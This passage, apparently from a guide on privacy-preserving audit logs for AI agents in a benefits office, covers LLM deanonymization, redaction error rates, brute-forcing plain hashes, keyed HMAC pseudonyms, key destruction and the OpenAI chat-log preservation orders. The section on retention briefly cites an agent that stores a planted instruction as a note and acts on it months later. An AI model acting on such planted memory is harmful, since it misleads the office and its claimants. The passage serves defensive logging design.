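That took reporters' time, which used to protect most people in such a dataset. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can now do the work. An agent with internet access identified users of the forum Hacker News, and people whom Anthropic had interviewed about AI, from pseudonymous profiles and conversations alone. For larger numbers of people, the researchers used a three-step method:

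1. A model extracts details that bear on identity from each person's text.
2. A search finds the most similar profiles in a second collection.
3. A model compares the best candidates and rejects doubtful matches.

At its best, the method had 68% recall at 90% precision. With 1,000 possible matches, it would match 680 people correctly and about 76 wrongly. The best method without a language model found almost no matches at the same precision.

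These people had written a good deal about themselves, and many had another public profile they could be matched to. A caseworker's short requests contain less personal detail. But a colleague trying to work out which of 40 caseworkers wrote a message has a much easier task than someone searching a whole forum, and might need only one of the writer's emails for comparison. The EDPB warns that re-identification generally becomes more likely over time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and recommends checking periodically that anonymised data is still anonymous.

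### What automatic redaction misses

Redaction software looks for personal details in text and removes them or replaces them with labels. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) scores it on two kinds of error. The software can miss personal details, which in a log would expose people, or remove business terms it should have kept, which would destroy evidence.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several tools on narratives from criminal cases as part of work on hiding race from prosecutors who decide on charges.

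| Tool | Cases with at least one missed name |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |

The researchers' own tool, bc2, did better on names, but its first version let through information about race in 30.0% of cases, partly because its instructions didn't cover abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The researchers had an interest in bc2 doing well, and criminal case narratives may contain many more names than an agent's log, so the office's error rates could be quite different.

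A redaction tool looks much worse when scored per log than per detail, because one miss is enough to expose someone. Suppose a tool catches 98% of personal details and a run's log contains 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the tool has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of catching all 20, so about a third of such logs would still contain a personal detail. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test of redaction on images of documents, therefore reports leakage per document alongside the usual scores per detail. It also distinguishes between direct identifiers, details that link records, and context that could reveal a person. A phrase like "the lad from the bakery fire" is context, and a tool that looks for names would leave it in.

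Removing harmless text can be as common a failure as missing personal details. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) re-examined tutoring chats that a company had already redacted. It found 201 messages that still contained personal details, including 159 names that Presidio had missed. But the chats were about maths and full of numbers, and the software had removed many harmless ones. Reviewers rejected 99.36% of the supposed driving licence numbers and 93.33% of the supposed phone numbers.

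The benefits agent's log is full of dates. If redaction turned its message into "The deadline is [DATE]", the office could no longer see the mistake. Redaction is useful for copies sent to engineers or suppliers, but the office also needs the original text, encrypted and accessible to few people.

### Why a plain hash can't hide a staff number

An office may think it can hide caseworker 4417 by storing a digest of the number. A hash function can't be run backwards, but nobody needs to run it backwards when there are so few possible inputs. Someone who has the log can:

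1. compute the digest of 0000, then 0001, and so on up to 9999;
2. compare each result with the digest in the log;
3. stop at 4417, where the two match.

An attacker computing a million hashes a second, which is slow for an ordinary computer, can try all 10,000 possible staff numbers in a hundredth of a second. Trying all billion possible nine-digit national identity numbers would take under 17 minutes. Adding a random value to each staff number before hashing doesn't help if the log also stores that value, because the attacker can add it to every guess. The EDPB cites pseudonyms that are easy to reverse in this way as a simple example of data that is clearly not anonymous.

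Digests of longer text, such as those in Sharif's log format, can have the same weakness. If the office's letters differ only in the name and the date, someone with a list of claimants could generate every possible letter and find the one whose digest matches.

### A keyed code, step by step

A secret key removes the weakness. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* notes that a message authentication code, which combines a hash function with a secret key, is a stronger pseudonym than a simple hash. HMAC is a common type:

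`code = HMAC-SHA-256(key, staff number)`

Someone without the key can still list all 10,000 staff numbers but can't compute their codes. Guessing a random 256-bit key would mean trying up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, far more than any computer could try. The office could build its log around these codes.

Names can be replaced with codes before anything is stored in the log. When a caseworker signs in, a separate service receives her staff number and returns a code, such as c7e2. The log stores the code, her role and the period covered by the key used to generate the code, but never her staff number.

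**The key should be held by a separate party.** If the engineers who read the log also hold the key, they can look up anyone in it. The office's data protection officer or an outside trustee could hold the key instead, but should not be able to read the log, so that neither side can connect a person to a prompt without the other.

**The key holder should release a name only under stated conditions.** A request might have to identify one log record, give a reason such as a complaint or suspected misuse, and have two people's approval. Because the code can't be reversed, the key holder computes the code of every staff number until one matches c7e2. The same method broke the plain hash, but here only the key holder can use it. The key holder returns one name, but not the key, and records the release. A claimant should also be able to make a request, because otherwise the office could protect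 itself by never making one. Ezell and colleagues likewise recommend that developers and deployers give sensitive information to incident investigators on request.

**Changing the key regularly**, say each month, gives the same caseworker a new code each time, so nobody can follow her through the log for years. Even a month may be too long, because a colleague with the rota could compare the days c7e2 appears with everyone's shifts, and might need only a week or two of entries to identify the person without the key. But frequent changes can also hide repeated misuse. If someone looks up a neighbour twice a month for a year, the searches appear under 12 codes. The key holder could confirm that the 12 codes belong to one person, without naming that person until the evidence justifies it.

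An organisation can also use different keys to give an outside party different codes from those it uses internally, as ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* explains. If that party suffers a breach, the data stays protected as long as the key hasn't leaked too.

**The office can delete data by destroying keys.** When the retention period for March ends, the key holder destroys the March key, and nobody can then recompute that month's codes, even from a forgotten backup. For prompts and letters, the office can encrypt each run's text under a separate key and destroy that key later. This suits a hash-chained log because the encrypted text stays in place and the chain still passes its check, whereas erasing the text would change the record's digest and break the chain.

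Destroying the staff key does not by itself make the records anonymous. The role, site and minute may still identify one person, and anyone who has already learned that c7e2 is Marsh will still know. The office would also have to remove those fields, make them less precise, or destroy the keys that encrypt them.

NIST's control AU-3(3), an enhancement of AU-3, supports this kind of design. Under it, the organisation limits the personal information in audit records to the elements it identified in a privacy risk assessment. The office would therefore have to justify each personal detail in the log, and could find that it needs a code and a role but not a name or an email address. It should agree with the auditor in advance whether a code meets AU-3's identity requirement when another party holds the key. The office's case is stronger if it has tested the release process and knows it can get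 a name within a day or two.

### Six months, two years or longer

The AI Act's six-month minimum can be too short for a slow attack. In the earlier example, an agent saves an instruction as a note in January and acts on it in September. By then, an office that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of where the note came from. The office could avoid this by keeping the record of each saved note for as long as the agent can read the note, and for the ordinary retention period after that.

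Keeping everything longer would also help, but it increases what a thief can steal. An office with 5,000 runs a day holds 150,000 runs if it deletes them after 30 days, about 900,000 if it deletes them after six months, and 3.65 million if it deletes them after two years. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. Version identifiers and tool names reveal little about anyone, so keeping them for years is easier to justify than keeping the text of claimants' files.

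#### OpenAI's chat logs and the *New York Times*

An organisation can also lose control over how long it keeps logs. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and feared that OpenAI was losing it because the company normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them.

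On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers, none of whom were parties to the case. OpenAI had promised to delete those users' chats within 30 days, but now had to store them with no fixed end date. The order did not affect customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored no data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Judge Wang ended the general duty to preserve new logs, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

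The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about which chats the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

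The chats became part of the case even though identifying details had been removed. The court considered users' privacy sufficiently protected partly because of that removal, and partly because an order restricted who could see the chats and how they could use them. Given the error rates of redaction tools, some identifying details probably remained. If only 1% of the 20 million chats still contained one, that would be 200,000 chats.

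Destroying keys on a published schedule limits what a court can later demand, but only if the office destroys them before it expects a lawsuit. After that, destroying a relevant key could count as destroying evidence, so the office needs a way to keep one run without keeping all the others. Because each run's text has its own encryption key, the office can keep the key to the claimant's run and let the rest expire. The key holder can also look up the name behind the caseworker's code, seal it and still destroy the March key on time, as long as nobody else's March records are in dispute.
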